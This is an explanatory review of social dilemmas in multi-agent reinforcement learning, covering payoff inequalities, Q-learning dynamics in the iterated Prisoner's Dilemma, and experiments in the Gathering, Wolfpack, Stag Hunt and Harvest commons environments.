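# Social Dilemmas and Sequential Moral Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: How Agents Learn to Cooperate or Defect

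## What a social dilemma is and how learning agents end up in one

Multi-agent reinforcement learning studies several agents that learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each adjusting its behaviour to the rewards it collects. When each agent has its own reward, they can all learn to pursue it more effectively and still end up with less than if they had cooperated. Game theorists call this a social dilemma. Familiar examples include a fishery that every boat has reason to overfish and a shared kitchen that nobody cleans. Researchers build small artificial worlds with the same structure to find out when learning agents cooperate and when they do not.

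### Payoffs, greed and fear

The smallest social dilemma has two players, who choose at the same moment between two actions, cooperate and defect. Four numbers describe it. Each player receives R (the reward) when both cooperate and P (the punishment) when both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives T (the temptation) and the cooperator receives S (the sucker's payoff). Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, call such a game a social dilemma when the numbers satisfy four conditions:

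1. R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S: mutual cooperation beats being the only cooperator.
3. 2R > T + S: steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R, or P > S, or both.

The fourth condition gives players a reason to defect. T > R means that a player facing a cooperator earns more by defecting, which is usually called greed. P > S means that defecting also earns more against a defector, which is called fear. Both words are labels for inequalities, so a program with no emotions can have either motive.

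Three classic games differ in which motive is present. The numbers are those of Leibo and colleagues.

| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | yes | no |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | no | yes |

A player's best response is the choice that earns them the most, given what the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which every player is playing a best response, so no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

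In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the best response whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round. In Chicken, two defectors get nothing, so the best response to a defector is to cooperate and get 1. In equilibrium, therefore, one player defects and the other cooperates. In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Neither player is tempted to defect if the other cooperates, but a player who doubts that the other will cooperate has good reason to defect.

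### From single actions to policies

In a matrix of four payoffs, cooperating and defecting are each a single action. Real dilemmas take time, and a player has to work out how to cooperate as well as whether to. The standard model for this is the Markov game. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, and a rule giving the probability of each next state from the current state and everyone's actions. Each agent also has a reward function that depends on the state and everyone's actions.

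An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action from what it observes. Its return is the total reward it collects, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its full value and a reward ten steps away for about 35%. We can also interpret $\gamma$ as the chance that the game continues after each round.

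Best response and Nash equilibrium carry over directly, with policies replacing single choices and expected returns replacing payoffs. The idea of a dilemma also carries over to sequential social dilemmas, where whole policies count as cooperating or defecting and their long-run returns replace the payoffs R, P, S and T.

The iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the same two players meet round after round, is one of the simplest Markov games with a social dilemma. If agents remember only the previous round, the state is the pair of actions they last took, so there are four states. A deterministic policy picks one of two actions in each state, so there are sixteen such policies.

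### A cooperative equilibrium on paper

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 2. Whatever the other player does, a player who defects gains 1 and reduces the other's payoff by 2. In a single round, both players therefore defect and each get 2, when they would each have got 3 by cooperating.

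Repetition allows punishment. Suppose the other player follows the policy that game theorists call Grim: cooperate as long as both players cooperated last time, and after any defection defect for good. An agent that always cooperates with Grim earns 3 every round, which comes to

$$3+3\gamma+3\gamma^2+\dots=\frac{3}{1-\gamma}.$$

An agent that defects now earns 4 once. From then on it faces a permanent defector, and its best reply is to defect as well and take 2 a round:

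$$4+2\gamma+2\gamma^2+\dots=4+\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

Multiplying both returns by $1-\gamma$ reduces the comparison to 3 against $4-2\gamma$, so cooperation does at least as well when $\gamma$ is at least 1/2. At 1/2 the two returns tie at 6, and at 0.9 they are 30 for cooperating and 22 for defecting.

Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, derived the general condition, $\gamma>(T-R)/(T-P)$. The inequality is strict because they require one action to be strictly better than the other. They checked which of the sixteen policies with one-round memory could be optimal, in every state, against a copy of itself. Only three policies pass for a range of discount factors, apart from special cases that pass only at one exact value.

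Grim is one of the three, and always defecting is another. Always defecting passes at any discount factor, because cooperating with a permanent defector lowers a player's payoff from 2 to 1. The third policy is win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates after both players made the same choice and defects after they made different ones. It is more forgiving than Grim, since a single defection leads to only one round of mutual defection before cooperation resumes. With these payoffs it is too forgiving, because a defector gains 1 now and loses 1 a round later, which is a net gain under any discounting.

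At a discount factor of 0.9, two of these equilibria remain. Grim gives each player a discounted return of 30, and permanent defection gives each player 20. Tennant and colleagues trained selfish learners on this game at that discount factor, and the learners ended in mutual defection.

### How Q-learning works

The learners in question used Q-learning, one of the oldest and simplest reinforcement learning methods. A Q-learner keeps a table with one number, $Q(s,a)$, for each state $s$ and action $a$. The number estimates the return the agent will get if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then always takes whichever action its table rates highest. For the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma the table has eight entries. After every round the agent corrects one of them:

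$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

Inside the brackets, $r$ is the reward the agent just received and $s'$ is the new state. The term $\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$ is the table's highest estimate for that state, and it stands in for all the reward the agent expects from there on. Multiplying this term by $\gamma$ and adding $r$ gives a new estimate of the action's value. Subtracting the old estimate, $Q(s,a)$, gives the error. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error the agent corrects in each update.

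Suppose both players defected last round, the agent's estimate for defecting again is 10, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The agent defects, receives 2 and returns to the same state, where its highest estimate is still 10. The new estimate is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, so the error is 1 and the entry rises to 10.1. If both players keep defecting, the entry eventually settles at 20, the return from mutual defection forever, because 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20.

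Q-learners explore because an agent that always took its highest-rated action would never learn how good the others are. Under the usual method, epsilon-greedy, the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and its highest-rated action otherwise.

The formula does not include the other player. An agent that learns this way is an independent learner, meaning it treats the other agents as part of the environment. Leibo and colleagues also used independent learners, but with a neural network instead of the table because their games have too many states to list.

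### Why the learners miss it

Two Q-learners may come to defect because defecting earns more against a partner who acts at random. In Tennant and colleagues' runs, exploration starts fully random and falls steadily to zero, so each agent at first faces such a partner. Cooperating then earns 2 on average and defecting earns 3, and the agent's actions don't affect the partner's later behavior. At a discount factor of 0.9, the true values are 29 for cooperating and 30 for defecting in every state. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, note that when both players act uniformly at random, always defecting is the only policy the learning equations support.

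As the randomness fades, both agents start to act on what they have learned, and each faces a partner that mostly defects. An occasional experiment with cooperation earns a reward of 1, when defection would have earned 2. *Learned Collusion* (2023) describes this as a trap, since experiments against a mostly defecting partner confirm that defection is best. With more experimentation and faster learning, its simulated pairs escaped fairly often, but joint cooperation soon broke down again. Cooperating has its 8-point advantage only against a partner that already plays Grim, and neither learner starts out playing it.

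Learning is hard even against a partner that already plays Grim. Usui and Ueda trained a Q-learner against one in a game with slightly different payoffs. The partner stopped cooperating for good the first time the learner defected, so the learner could sample defection after mutual cooperation only once per game, and its estimate of that action's value stayed wrong. The error happened to favour cooperation, so the learner still ended up playing Grim with a discount factor of 0.2, which is low enough for defection to be optimal. When the partner made random mistakes 1% of the time, cooperation could restart, the learner visited every state often enough, and it learned the optimal strategy at both discount factors tested.

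Exploration also undermines cooperation between two agents that have both learned Grim. Suppose each acts at random one round in ten. Mutual cooperation then breaks down with a probability of nearly 10% every round, but it resumes only if both agents cooperate by accident in the same round, which has a 1 in 400 chance. Over a long game, the two would both cooperate in 2.5% of rounds.

This fits the results of Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*. They let pairs of Q-learners explore at a constant rate for 200 million rounds, across 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings. The pairs kept moving from one combination of policies to another. Grim was practically absent. Where cooperation dominated, the pairs used more forgiving policies such as win-stay, lose-shift.

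Meylahn and Schäfer also give a formula for the discount factor above which cooperation should take up most of the time. It is a rule of thumb, though a good one: it scored between 0.85 and 0.95 on a measure where 1 is perfect and always giving the same answer earns at most 0.5. For the payoffs 3, 1, 4 and 2 it demands a discount factor above 2, which is impossible. (Their simulations stopped at 0.85, so 0.9 is a slight extrapolation.)

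Another difficulty is that the partner is learning too. Q-learning's estimates are proven to converge to the true values if the environment stays fixed and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. A second learner breaks the first condition, because whenever one agent improves its policy, the other's experience changes. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) puts this problem, called non-stationarity, first among the difficulties of the field. The estimates in an agent's table end up averaging over policies its partner no longer follows. And because the update has no term for the partner's learning, an agent cannot take into account that defecting today teaches the partner to defect tomorrow.

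Self-interested learners do not always learn to defect. Bertrand and colleagues proved that Q-learners can move from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift if their initial estimates are optimistic enough. Defecting yields less than the agent's estimate, so the estimate falls until it is below the untested estimate for cooperating, and the agent switches. The proof relies heavily on both players sharing one table, which makes them switch in the same round and immediately experience mutual cooperation. It also requires win-stay, lose-shift to be an equilibrium of the game, which it is not under the payoffs used here.

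Other work points the same way, with details of the learning process deciding the outcome:

- *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) maps two-player results by learning rate and discount factor, and the map has separate regions of high cooperation, low cooperation and full defection.
- In *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026), where the players' actions also change the environment, a moderate amount of exploration led agents to cooperation from any starting point. Too much undermined it.
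- *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) covers learners that adjust their policies by small steps in whichever direction pays. Isolated pairs of them end in mutual defection, but a population whose members learn at different speeds can escape, because the slow learners are still reciprocating when the others have stopped.

At an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Whether learning agents reach one depends on their initial strategies, how they explore and which other agents are learning alongside them.

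### Public goods and commons

Social dilemmas with more than two agents usually take one of two forms. In a public goods dilemma, cooperating means giving up something of one's own to produce a good everyone enjoys, and defecting means free-riding. Suppose four agents hold one unit each and may put it into a pot, which is doubled and split equally among all four. If everyone contributes, each ends up with 2, and if nobody does, each keeps 1. But a contributor gets back only half of its own unit, so an agent that keeps its unit while the other three contribute ends up with 2.5.

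Contributing can still beat universal defection if enough others join in. Two contributors only break even, at 1 each, while three get 1.5 each. Du and colleagues call the smallest number of contributors who do better than under universal defection the minimum viable coalition. It is three here, and dilemmas where it is large generally take more coordination to resolve.

In a commons dilemma, the good already exists, and cooperating means taking less of it. Fish stocks and pastures are the standard cases. Taking an extra unit might gain the taker 1 while the group loses 2 in regrowth, but the taker bears only a quarter of that loss.

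The arithmetic of a commons is much the same as for the pot, but the learning problem is different. In a public goods dilemma, an agent free rides by doing nothing, and it can learn that contributing helps only after it happens to contribute, which brings it no immediate reward. In a commons, an agent earns reward by harvesting. It has to learn to harvest less, although the damage from overuse appears later and is spread over everyone.

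### Three families of solutions

Agents can escape a social dilemma through changes to their goals, to how they respond to one another, or to the game itself. All three kinds of change can be tried on a game with the payoffs 3, 1, 4 and 2.

Motivational solutions change what an agent tries to maximize. Defecting raises the defector's payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 2, so an agent that weights the other player's payoff more than half as much as its own does better by cooperating, whatever the other player does.

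Strategic solutions leave the agents selfish and rely on how they respond to each other. For example, cooperating with an agent that plays Grim is in the other agent's own interest if the discount factor is high enough. Other strategic solutions are learning methods that let an agent account for how its actions will shape the other's later behaviour, which the plain Q-learner cannot do.

Structural solutions change the rules or the payoffs. A fine of more than 1 for each defection would make cooperation the best response to anything others do. Binding contracts are also structural solutions, because they add new moves to the game.

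A moral problem need not be a social dilemma. Two sellers who refuse to fix prices may be doing right by their customers, yet both earn less than if they had colluded. Duty-based ethics, as Tennant and colleagues describe it, judges an act by whether it breaks a norm, regardless of the reward. The corresponding Markov game is called a sequential moral dilemma. It has ethical policies available and at least one equilibrium that is not ethical, but the agents would not necessarily be better off behaving ethically.

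## Gathering and Wolfpack: when the outcome depends on what is easier to learn

To cooperate, people who share a fishing ground have to learn to fish, to judge how much the others are taking and to stop in time. Leibo and colleagues introduced sequential social dilemmas in 2017 to study situations like this, where agents learn whether to cooperate and how to do it at the same time. Their experiments suggest that whether agents cooperate depends partly on how hard it is to learn how, with agents tending towards whichever behaviour is easier to learn.

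### Defining a dilemma over policies

A matrix game with two actions leaves out several features of Markov games. A single step in a Markov game, such as turning left, is rarely cooperative or selfish by itself, so cooperation has to be judged from the agent's policy. Cooperation also comes in degrees, since an agent may attack its rival constantly, occasionally, or never. Agents can see what others are starting to do and adjust, though they usually see only part of the world.

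The definition by Leibo and colleagues starts from a Markov game $\mathcal{M}$ and two sets of policies with no members in common: $\Pi^C$, the cooperative ones, and $\Pi^D$, the defecting ones. Take a policy $\pi^C$ from the first set and $\pi^D$ from the second. Let $V_1^{\pi,\pi'}(s)$ be player 1's expected return when the game starts in state $s$, player 1 follows $\pi$ and player 2 follows $\pi'$. Then

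$$R(s)=V_1^{\pi^C,\pi^C}(s),\quad P(s)=V_1^{\pi^D,\pi^D}(s),$$
$$S(s)=V_1^{\pi^C,\pi^D}(s),\quad T(s)=V_1^{\pi^D,\pi^C}(s).$$

The two players are interchangeable, so player 2's returns give the same four numbers. The game is a sequential social dilemma if these numbers satisfy the social dilemma inequalities for some starting states.

Researchers sort policies into the two sets by choosing a measurable behaviour, such as how often a policy attacks, and two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperative, those above the upper one count as defecting, and those in between belong to neither set. Strictly, the dilemma is therefore the triple $(\mathcal{M},\Pi^C,\Pi^D)$, and the same game with different sets of policies might be a different dilemma or not a dilemma at all.

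The definition is still in use. *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of test environments, applies a version for any number of players, and *Fairness over Equality* (2026) extends it to players with unequal payoffs.

### Apples, wolves and the agents that learned

Both original games take place on a grid, in episodes of 1,000 steps. An agent sees a 16-by-21 patch of squares around and ahead of it. It can step in four directions, turn left or right, stand still or use a beam.

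In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 each. A collected apple grows back after a fixed number of steps. An agent hit twice by the other's beam leaves the game for a period set by the experimenters. Tagging a rival earns nothing directly, and its only benefit is having the apples to oneself until the rival returns. Leibo and colleagues measured defection as the number of times an agent fired, divided by the time both agents were in play.

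In Wolfpack, two agents play wolves that chase a prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance, called the capture radius, receives a reward. Each wolf gets more from a joint capture than from a solitary one, the rationale being that two wolves can better protect a carcass from scavengers. Cooperating means hunting together. Defection is measured as two minus the average number of wolves present at a capture, so the measure is 1 if every capture is solitary and 0 if every capture is joint.

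Each agent learned independently using a deep Q-network, a neural network that takes in what the agent sees and estimates the return from each action. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 32 units. Each agent stored its latest experiences (100,000 by default) in a replay memory and trained on random samples from it. The share of actions chosen at random fell from 100% to 10%. The default discount factor was 0.99, at which a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its value.

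The agents chose their actions from the current view alone. They could not remember whether the other agent had attacked them earlier.

### Scarcity, removal time and the team bonus

After 40 million training steps in Gathering, agents fired their beams most often where apples grew back slowly and tagged agents were removed for a long time. Both conditions make tagging more rewarding, because a long removal gives the attacker more time alone with the apples, and scarcity makes the rival's share more valuable. The differences between conditions appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When an agent's beam use did change, it nearly always increased.

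In Wolfpack, a larger team bonus and a wider capture radius both led to more joint captures. Part of the radius effect may come from the measure itself, because more distant wolves count as present when the radius is wider, even if they behave as before. To cooperate, some wolves met first and then hunted as a pair, while others found the prey and waited beside it for their partner.

### From trained agents to a payoff matrix

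Beam counts show how aggressive agents become, but a high count does not prove that they face a social dilemma. To check that, Leibo and colleagues estimated the four payoffs by experiment. The result is an empirical payoff matrix, and they made it as follows:

1. Train agents under different conditions.
2. Sort the resulting policies. In Gathering, the cooperators came from worlds with plentiful apples and short removals, and the defectors from worlds with scarce apples and long removals. In Wolfpack, the cooperators came from worlds with a wide radius and a large bonus, and the defectors from the opposite.
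3. Pick the version of the game to test, draw a cooperator and a defector for each player, and play all four pairings.
4. Repeat with new draws until the average rewards settle. These averages are R, S, T and P.
5. Check them against the inequalities.

Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, followed the same method in a small Stag Hunt and printed the numbers. Two agents on a 5 × 5 grid can catch a stag together for 25 each or pick a plant for 2, and an agent that reaches the stag alone loses 1. The cooperators were agents that had learned to hunt, and the defectors were agents that had settled for plants. In one version of the game, player 1's average rewards over 5,000 episodes were:

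| | Player 2 is a hunter | Player 2 is a forager |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 is a hunter | 15.29 | 0.49 |
| Player 1 is a forager | 2.02 | 1.98 |

The payoffs are R = 15.29, S = 0.49, T = 2.02 and P = 1.98. R is larger than both P and S, and 2R (30.58) is larger than T + S (2.51). The game is a Stag Hunt because there is fear (P is above S) but no greed (T is below R). A pair that always caught the stag together would earn 25 each, but these hunters earned about 15, so the matrix reflects how well the agents play as well as the rules of the game.

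In Gathering, most of the versions that were dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Greed comes from the chance to remove a peaceful rival and take every apple. Fear arises because an agent that stays peaceful against an aggressive one never has the apples to itself, whereas two aggressive agents tag each other in turn, so each has some time alone with them. Wolfpack produced Prisoner's Dilemmas, Chicken and Stag Hunts, depending on the radius and the bonus.

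### Same payoffs, opposite effects

Leibo and colleagues found that one change to the learners pushed behaviour in Gathering and Wolfpack in opposite directions. The payoff matrices alone would not predict this, since both games can reduce to a Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Change to the agents | Beam use in Gathering | Lone captures in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Larger network | more | fewer |
| Larger replay memory | fewer | fewer |
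| Higher discount factor | more | more |

"Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas" attributes the effect of network size to how hard each skill is to learn. To defect in Gathering, an agent must line up its beam with a moving rival and hit it twice. To cooperate, it only has to walk to apples, and it can mostly ignore the other agent. An agent with a larger network has more capacity to learn the harder skill, so it defects more. In Wolfpack, cooperating is harder because the agent must coordinate with another moving agent, while a lone hunter can ignore its partner. Agents with larger networks therefore cooperate more in Wolfpack.

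This is a plausible reading of the results, but it rests on comparing two network sizes in each game. Leibo and colleagues did not separately measure how long agents take to learn to aim or to hunt in pairs.

Their account of replay memory is similar. A larger memory, of a million experiences, gives an agent more examples of the other's behavior. They suggest that this helps agents in Gathering dodge the beam more than it helps them aim, and that it helps the wolves in Wolfpack coordinate. But a larger memory also holds older experiences. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) warn in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* that stored experience goes out of date as the other agent learns, which can confuse the learner. The benefit of more data must have outweighed this problem in both games.

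Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, found that smaller batches helped Q-learners escape from mutual defection in a Stag Hunt. They use "batch" to mean the set of experiences that an agent averages in one update, and small batches make the updates noisier. Leibo and colleagues used the word for the whole store of experiences, so the two results do not contradict each other.

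### Separating difficulty from temptation

If difficulty matters, changing how hard it is to cooperate should change the outcome even when the payoffs stay fixed. Yasir and colleagues ran almost exactly this test, using eight versions of their Stag Hunt with the same rewards. The versions differed in whether the agents and the stag started in fixed or random places, and in whether the stag walked towards the nearest agent or wandered at random. The agents learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that adjusts a policy directly and limits how far each update can move it.

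When the stag came to the agents, they learned to hunt together much of the time. In three of the four versions with a wandering stag, they almost always foraged for plants instead. The payoffs alone do not explain this. If the partner hunts with probability $p$, hunting earns $25p-(1-p)$ on average and foraging earns 2, so hunting is better whenever $p$ exceeds 3/26, or about 12%.

The agents were also capable of learning to hunt. Yasir and colleagues first trained new agents in a world where plants gave no reward and each step carried a small penalty, then restored the reward for plants. These agents kept hunting often enough to earn far more than the foragers. Without that practice, even twelve times as much training and a search over learning settings did not help.

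Yasir and colleagues say the foragers reached the safer of the game's two equilibria. Another of their results suggests that the other equilibrium may instead have been harder to learn. They trained a single controller to choose both agents' moves and maximise their combined reward, and it did badly in the same three versions. This controller had no partner to distrust, so fear in the game-theoretic sense cannot explain its failure.

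This makes it risky to infer selfishness from a low score. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, guard against this mistake by teaching agents the skills first. Their PPO agents start alone in the environment, and other agents join one at a time. In a game where apples grow only if someone cleans a river, every agent begins with a policy that can already clean and harvest. The aim is to measure the game's incentives and avoid "artefacts of poor policy choices".

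The peaceful behaviour that is easy to learn in Gathering is also a rather inefficient way to share apples. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had language models write programs to control the agents in a ten-agent version of the game. With a simple hand-written program that walked to the nearest apple and never fired, the group collected 1.29 apples per step. With the best programs, written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, it collected 4.59. When the models received feedback on measures such as equality as well as reward, they wrote programs that did not attack and divided the field into territories, so that each agent went for the apples nearest to it. Leibo and colleagues had already noted that fully efficient cooperation in Gathering may require coordination, since two peaceful agents can waste time heading for the same apple.

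When reward was the only feedback, the models wrote elaborate combat routines, although Gemini's programs still collected 4.58 apples per step. All ten agents ran the same program, so none could gain at the expense of agents running a different one. The experiment therefore tests how well copies of a program can share a field, but not whether a selfish agent would stay in its own territory.

### Why patient agents defected more

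A higher discount factor made agents defect more in both games. In Gathering, this is likely because an agent has to take time away from picking apples to aim at its rival, and benefits only once the rival is gone. Agents that heavily discount the future have little reason to do this. Where apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, removing a rival brought no benefit, and even agents with a high discount factor stayed peaceful.

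The Wolfpack result is odd because waiting for a partner also means accepting a delay for a larger reward, and Leibo and colleagues don't explain it. A longer horizon may make returns harder to estimate, which would hinder learning to hunt in a pair, the more difficult skill, but this is a guess.

In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, patience can support cooperation, because players remember the last round and can retaliate. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, notes that policies that ignore the past can sustain only the equilibria of the single-round game, however patient the agents are. The agents in Gathering had no record of past attacks, so they could not punish an attacker later.

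Patience can also be useful to agents that have no memory of the other player. Geng and colleagues studied a game in which each cooperator gives up $c$ to provide a benefit to the other player. The benefit is $b_A$ when the environment is in good condition and only $b_B$ when it is degraded. Any defection leaves the environment degraded for the next round, and joint cooperation restores it. The agents see the condition of the environment but not each other's past moves.

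Suppose both agents cooperate in either condition. An agent that defects once saves $c$ now and loses $b_A-b_B$ one round later, so cooperation is stable if

$$\gamma(b_A-b_B)>c.$$

With a cost of 1 and benefits of 4 and 2, the discount factor has to be above 1/2. In simulations, Q-learners that started by defecting learned to cooperate in both conditions.

The effect of patience therefore depends on which consequences of defection come late. In the game of Geng and colleagues, it is the harm a defector suffers from its own defection, whereas in Gathering it is the gain. Reputation can also delay the harm, and in *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), where Q-learners carry reputations, a higher discount factor led to markedly more cooperation. These results limit the 2017 finding to agents and games like those of Leibo and colleagues, but they don't refute it. Garrido-Merchán concludes that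 comparing two algorithms' cooperation rates means little unless both have the same memory and the same discount factor.

### How far to trust the labels

An empirical payoff matrix depends on the policies used to estimate it. The cooperators in Gathering were trained where apples were plentiful, so they had seldom faced an aggressive rival. When they met defectors trained under scarcity, they may have done badly partly because they had never learned to dodge attacks. That would lower S and make fear of exploitation look like a stronger reason to defect than it would be for a peaceful agent with some experience of attacks.

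Beam counts are also ambiguous, because agents can fire to punish as well as to rob. In *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, Gao and Ventresca (2026) describe firing in a related harvesting game as a punishment, but they also count shots as a measure of aggressiveness. An agent that fired only at attackers might help keep the peace, but a threshold on beam use could class it as a defector. The matrix also covers only two kinds of policy, so mutual defection can be an equilibrium of the matrix even if a third policy, such as conditional retaliation, would do better in the full game.

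Wang and colleagues train all policies in the same game, rather than in different worlds, and vary how much weight an agent gives to the other's reward. They then blend a cooperative policy with a defecting one to get intermediate degrees of cooperation. Their definition needs no thresholds because it only requires one policy to be more cooperative than the other. They also built an agent with the memory that the original learners lacked. It uses a network to estimate how cooperative its opponent is from recent behaviour, and replies with a slightly more cooperative policy. In Gathering, such agents cooperated with copies of themselves and avoided exploitation by selfish opponents. However, the designers supplied the rule of reciprocity, so the experiment does not show that self-interested agents would discover it.

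Willis and colleagues use a benchmark instead of a threshold, so they don't have to decide how many shots make an agent a defector. They count a group as fully cooperative if it earns as much in total as agents trained to maximise the group's reward. Their definition of a dilemma also has a stricter condition than the original, requiring the total to rise when an agent switches from defecting to cooperating, whatever the others do. The benchmark still depends on training, however. Agents that share a team reward can become "lazy" because each is rewarded for the others' work, and if the group learns badly, the benchmark will be too low.

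## Harvesting a shared field: overuse, recovery and exclusion

In Gathering, every picked apple grows back after a while, so agents can fight over the supply but cannot destroy it. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced the harsher commons game, in which apples grow back only if there are other apples left nearby. Its twelve agents learned to pick every apple in the field. The group later recovered by knocking its own members out of the game, though it is debatable whether that counts as cooperation.

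### Why the last apple matters

An agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it collects. At every step, a new apple may grow in an empty spot, with a probability that depends on how many apples are within two squares. The average wait for a new apple there is one divided by that probability.

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
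| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps |

An episode lasts about 1,000 steps, after which the field resets. In an isolated patch of five spots shaped like a plus sign, each spot is within two squares of the other four. An agent that always leaves three apples standing has two empty spots, each with a 5% chance of regrowth per step. It can pick an apple every 10 steps on average, or about 100 in an episode. If it always leaves only one standing, it gets about 40. If it takes all five at the start, it gets only those five.

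An agent with the patch to itself should therefore spare the last apple. At the discount factor of 0.99 that these agents used, regrowth of 0.04 apples per step is worth about 4 apples, while eating the last apple is worth 1. But if twelve agents share the regrowth equally, each share is worth only a third of an apple, so each agent does better by eating the last apple, even if the other eleven would have spared it.

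The agents have a beam, as in Gathering, but here a single hit removes the target for 25 steps. The learners are the same kind of small, independent deep Q-networks.

### Four measures of a group

When one agent learns alone, its return shows whether it is improving. In a group, every agent can get better at finding apples while all of them collect fewer. Perolat and colleagues therefore tracked four measures of the group. With $N$ agents, $T$ steps and a return of $R^i$ for agent $i$, they are as follows, averaged over episodes:

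$$U=\frac{\sum_i R^i}{T},\qquad E=1-\frac{\sum_i\sum_j|R^i-R^j|}{2N\sum_i R^i},$$

$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i t^i,\qquad P=\frac{NT-\sum_i\sum_t I^i_t}{T}.$$

- Efficiency, $U$, is the number of apples the whole group collects per step.
- Equality, $E$, is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It is 1 if all agents collect the same amount and 1/12 if one of twelve agents collects everything.
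- Sustainability, $S$, is the average time at which agents collect apples, where $t^i$ is the average for agent $i$. Steady harvesting over 1,000 steps gives about 500. A group that strips the field in the first 200 steps cannot score above 200.
- Peace, $P$, is the average number of agents in play, since $I^i_t$ is 1 when agent $i$ is out of the game at step $t$ and 0 otherwise.

The names slightly overstate what the formulas measure. Sustainability depends on when agents pick apples, not on how many are left at the end. The peace measure ignores shots that miss, so a group that fired constantly but never hit anyone would get a perfect score. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) still uses the same four measures.

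### Plenty, collapse and recovery

Before training a group, Perolat and colleagues trained one agent alone on a small map, where even a player moving at random sometimes picks every apple. The agent learned a nearly optimal route and harvested sustainably, so these learners can learn restraint when they keep all its benefits. This does not prove that twelve of them could coordinate their restraint on a large map. Training a single controller for all twelve, as Yasir and colleagues did for their two hunters, would test that more directly.

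The group went through three phases. For roughly the first 900 episodes, apples stayed plentiful. The agents began by wandering at random and picking whatever they came across, and the group collected nearly as much as it ever would. The agents found no benefit in tagging and soon stopped, so peace rose. They also learned to head for the densest patches.

Around episode 900, the agents had learned to harvest so quickly that the apples had no time to regrow. At the worst point, the field was bare about 500 steps into the episode, and the agents collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random.

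The recovery began around episode 1,500. When apples were scarce, the agents learned that tagging a rival left more for themselves, and they gradually began tagging when apples were more abundant too. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose and eventually slightly exceeded their original levels.

Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to there being fewer active agents. One hit every five steps is enough to keep five of the twelve agents out of the game on average, which gives the apples time to regrow even if no agent learns to spare them. A run without the beam supports this explanation, because sustainability ended considerably lower and the agents often exhausted the field. The beam might also help because an agent that is chasing and aiming is not picking apples. Training smaller groups without beams would show how much of the recovery comes from having fewer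 agents alone.

Later studies have reproduced the collapse more reliably than the recovery. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu (2026) trained a baseline group of ten independent deep Q-learners in Harvest, now the usual name for the commons game. Their average return peaked near 67 apples and then fell to about 50, while the average time of collection dropped from about step 480 to step 260. These agents could also tag one another, and training ran past 5,000 episodes, but their return did not recover. They could see only five squares in each direction, compared with twenty ahead in the 2017 game, which may have made rivals harder to hit. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), the baseline learners' collective reward in Harvest also peaked and then settled well below that level.

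Perolat and colleagues suggest that trial and error may sometimes be enough to manage a commons, without negotiation or sophisticated reasoning. Their own group of simulated agents supports this, but success seems to depend partly on the agents having a beam and the right conditions for learning to use it.

### Territories and who gets them

Economists have long argued that a sole owner has a reason to conserve a resource, because the owner keeps the future harvest. To see whether ownership could emerge through learning, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents. That agent learned to patrol a small part of the map and drive the others out. It kept a healthy stock of apples there and collected more than the others, which generally exhausted the much larger area left to them.

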